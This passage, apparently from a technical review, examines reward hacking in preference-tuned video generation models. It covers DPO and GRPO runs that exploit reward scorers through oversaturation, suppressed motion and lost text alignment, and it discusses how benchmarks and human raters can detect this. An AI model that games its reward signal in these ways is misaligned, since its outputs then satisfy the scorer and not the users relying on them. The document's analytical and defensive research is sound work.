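*Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models* reports reward hacking with DPO. When a camera moves through a static scene, the positions of matching points in two frames must obey a geometric rule. The DPO labels favour clips that obey it, but the result depends on the software that matches the points. With the optical-flow program SEA-RAFT, the labels favoured oversaturated scenes, and the tuned model learned to exploit this. LightGlue, another matching program, tended to find points only in clean areas, so a clip with distorted areas could get a misleadingly good score. SIFT, an older method, didn't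 lead to comparable reward hacking.

The judge, VideoReward, was independent of the labels, but it also failed to penalize the oversaturation. It gave the SEA-RAFT version the highest win rate for visual quality, 80.3%.

The $\beta_t$ version of Flow-DPO also showed severe reward hacking, and again the training used only stored videos. Offline training limits what the policy can exploit, because the policy can learn only from differences that appear in the pairs. An online policy can produce a new kind of fault, receive a high score for it and then produce it more often. However, an offline policy can also develop new faults that no one labels, and DPO cannot correct them until someone collects new pairs.

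Training directly on human labels avoids a reward model's errors but not the annotators' biases, such as the preference for less movement in the DenseDPO experiments. A model that learns this preference isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because it has learned what the annotators preferred. But a user who asks for a video of a person running can still get too little movement, as can happen with reward hacking.

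However, people don't always prefer still videos. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) collected 500 votes from 25 people on edited videos, and the raters rejected both suppressed motion and motion that didn't belong to the source. Missing motion is easier to recognise in video editing than in most text-to-video comparisons, because the original clip shows how things should move.

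VideoReward's motion score failed the same test. When scoring versions of a clip with different amounts of motion, it ranked a version with suppressed motion first 98% of the time. Random scores would also do this fairly often if several versions had suppressed motion, but VideoReward's average scores consistently favored less motion. A reward model designed for the task agreed with the majority of raters in 87% of the trials that altered motion. Its agreement was lowest, at 77%, when the motion came from another video.

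This also affects reinforcement learning, because DanceGRPO and FewStepRL both used VideoReward's motion score as part of their reward.

### Lost motion and text alignment in reinforcement learning

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the higher a tuned model's training reward, the less movement its videos had. This held across all seven tuned models, and VideoReward's motion score also rose as movement fell. Most of the models differ in movement by less than one percentage point, so the exact order could be due to chance. But the model with by far the highest reward and motion score also produced videos with much less movement than any other, at 53.33 compared with 58.06 for the next lowest.

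The per-frame HPSv3 scores may have contributed to the damage, since LongCat-Video's developers found that HPSv3 favours static videos. DPO models trained on human labels showed similar damage, even though the judges and the algorithm were different.

Text alignment can suffer too. In *Learning What to Trust*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two Wan models with GRPO, using VideoCLIP-XL, which measures how well a video matches its prompt. They also measured VideoAlign's text score, which wasn't part of the reward.

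| Model | Training | VideoCLIP-XL (reward) | VideoAlign text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1, text to video | None | 2.656 | 1.064 |
| Wan2.1, text to video | GRPO | 2.671 | 0.898 |
| Wan2.1, text to video | GRPO with their correction | 2.679 | 1.119 |
| Wan2.2, image to video | None | 2.673 | 1.063 |
| Wan2.2, image to video | GRPO | 2.071 | 0.231 |
| Wan2.2, image to video | GRPO with their correction | 2.686 | 1.059 |

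The text-to-video result looks like reward hacking. One measure of text alignment rose slightly because the model trained on it, while another fell. The image-to-video result is worse, but it isn't reward hacking. The training reward fell as well, so GRPO failed to optimise its objective in that run.

The correction compares a prompt's average score with the score expected before training, and gives more weight to prompts whose clips score above it. It also exaggerates the differences between clips far from the expected score. This raised the text score for Wan2.1 and nearly restored it for Wan2.2, but both models' overall VideoAlign scores remained below those of their untuned versions.

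Adding text alignment to the reward doesn't guarantee that alignment will improve. Lin and colleagues trained image models on the sum of CLIPScore (which measures text alignment), HPSv2 and PickScore, and CLIPScore fell under all five score-only methods. Images for the same prompt differed little in CLIPScore, so the other two scores mostly determined which images had a positive advantage. For example, if two images have the same HPSv2 score, and one is 0.01 better on CLIPScore but 0.03 worse on PickScore, its total is lower and training makes it less likely.

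CLIPScore improved when its weight was raised to eight times that of the other scores, but those scores then stopped improving. The reward-gradient methods raised all three together, because the gradient contains a separate direction for each score at every point in the image. A single score per clip can't easily provide this advantage.

Xue and colleagues describe the same conflict between their four video rewards. More weight on text alignment could make videos less natural, and more weight on motion or appearance could make them match the prompt less closely. They tuned the weights to balance these goals, giving priority to visual quality.

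Reinforcement learning with a visual-quality reward doesn't have to make a model worse at following prompts. *RewardVerse* (2026) used GRPO with such a reward to improve Wan2.2-A14B. The gains on VBench were modest. The imaging score rose from 0.640 to 0.653, the text score rose from 0.428 to 0.446, and the general quality score barely changed.

### What held-out metrics and human judges can detect

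A benchmark total can hide a large loss of motion. VBench gives movement half the weight of each of the six other quality measures, and quality makes up 80% of the total. Movement therefore has a weight of

$$0.8\times\frac{0.5}{6.5}\approx 0.06.$$

If movement falls by ten points, the VBench total falls by only 0.6. A gain of one point on each of the other quality measures would add 0.74, more than offsetting the loss. In Lin and colleagues' results, the highest-reward model scored 5.56 points lower on movement than the AWM model. That alone lowers its total by 0.34, slightly more than the small actual difference of 0.32 between the two models.

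Measuring the amount of motion separately makes this visible, but it can't distinguish good motion from the flowing noise that Ding and colleagues' model learned to produce. A useful held-out evaluation would therefore have to measure the amount of motion, its quality and how well the video fits the prompt, each with a scorer not used in training.

Two reward models with similar names may measure different things. In *AesRM*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to judge colour, lighting, composition and visible defects in about 2,500 pairs of videos. VideoAlign's visual-quality score agreed with the specialists on only 52.9% of pairs, barely better than guessing, but it agrees with ordinary annotators on 75.3% of pairs without ties. One of the paper's new reward models agreed with the specialists on 68.9% of their pairs but with the ordinary annotators on only 51.6% of theirs.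 A video model tuned on one of these scores could look worse on the other without any reward hacking, because the two groups value different things.

A reward model's accuracy on videos like those it was trained on is also a poor predictor of how policy training will go. *SoliReward* (2025) argues that accuracy on videos from newer generators is a better predictor, because tuning moves the policy's outputs away from the reward model's training data. It also found that some reward models give many videos the same score. When this happens within a GRPO group, the policy has nothing to learn from, or tiny scoring errors determine the advantages.

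Human judges can detect problems that automatic scores miss, but what they notice depends on what they are asked to judge and what they are shown. In the DenseDPO study, raters noticed the loss of movement when they judged movement separately from overall preference. The editing study suggests that showing people a reference video would also help. Specialists may notice other faults. In the *AesRM* experiments, they found noticeable improvements in about 45% of the tuned model's videos, mostly in colour, light and composition.

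People who see only one clip per prompt can also miss a loss of variety, like the one in the DDPO faces. To notice it, they need to see several clips generated from the same prompt with different starting noise.

A fair comparison of reward hacking between methods also requires models that have gained about the same amount of reward. AWM's VBench total hardly changed in the video experiment, but its training reward hardly changed either, so the result doesn't show that AWM resists reward hacking. Lin and colleagues make the same point about their reward-gradient runs.

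In their image experiments, they made a better comparison by matching checkpoints with similar accuracy. They trained two versions of DiffusionNFT to render text correctly, one with an auxiliary network and one without. When the version without the network had reached 85.0% accuracy, its HPSv3 score had fallen from 12.86 to 10.64. When the version with the network had reached 82.9%, its score had fallen to 7.58, a much larger loss of image quality.

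Such a test on video could include a DPO run on the same reward. The same scorer would label DPO's pairs and score the online methods' rollouts, and the comparison would use checkpoints with equal scores on new prompts. Raters who didn't know which method made each clip would judge motion, prompt fit and visual quality separately. If DPO lost less on these measures at the same reward, that would be evidence that it resists reward hacking and hasn't simply learned less from the reward.
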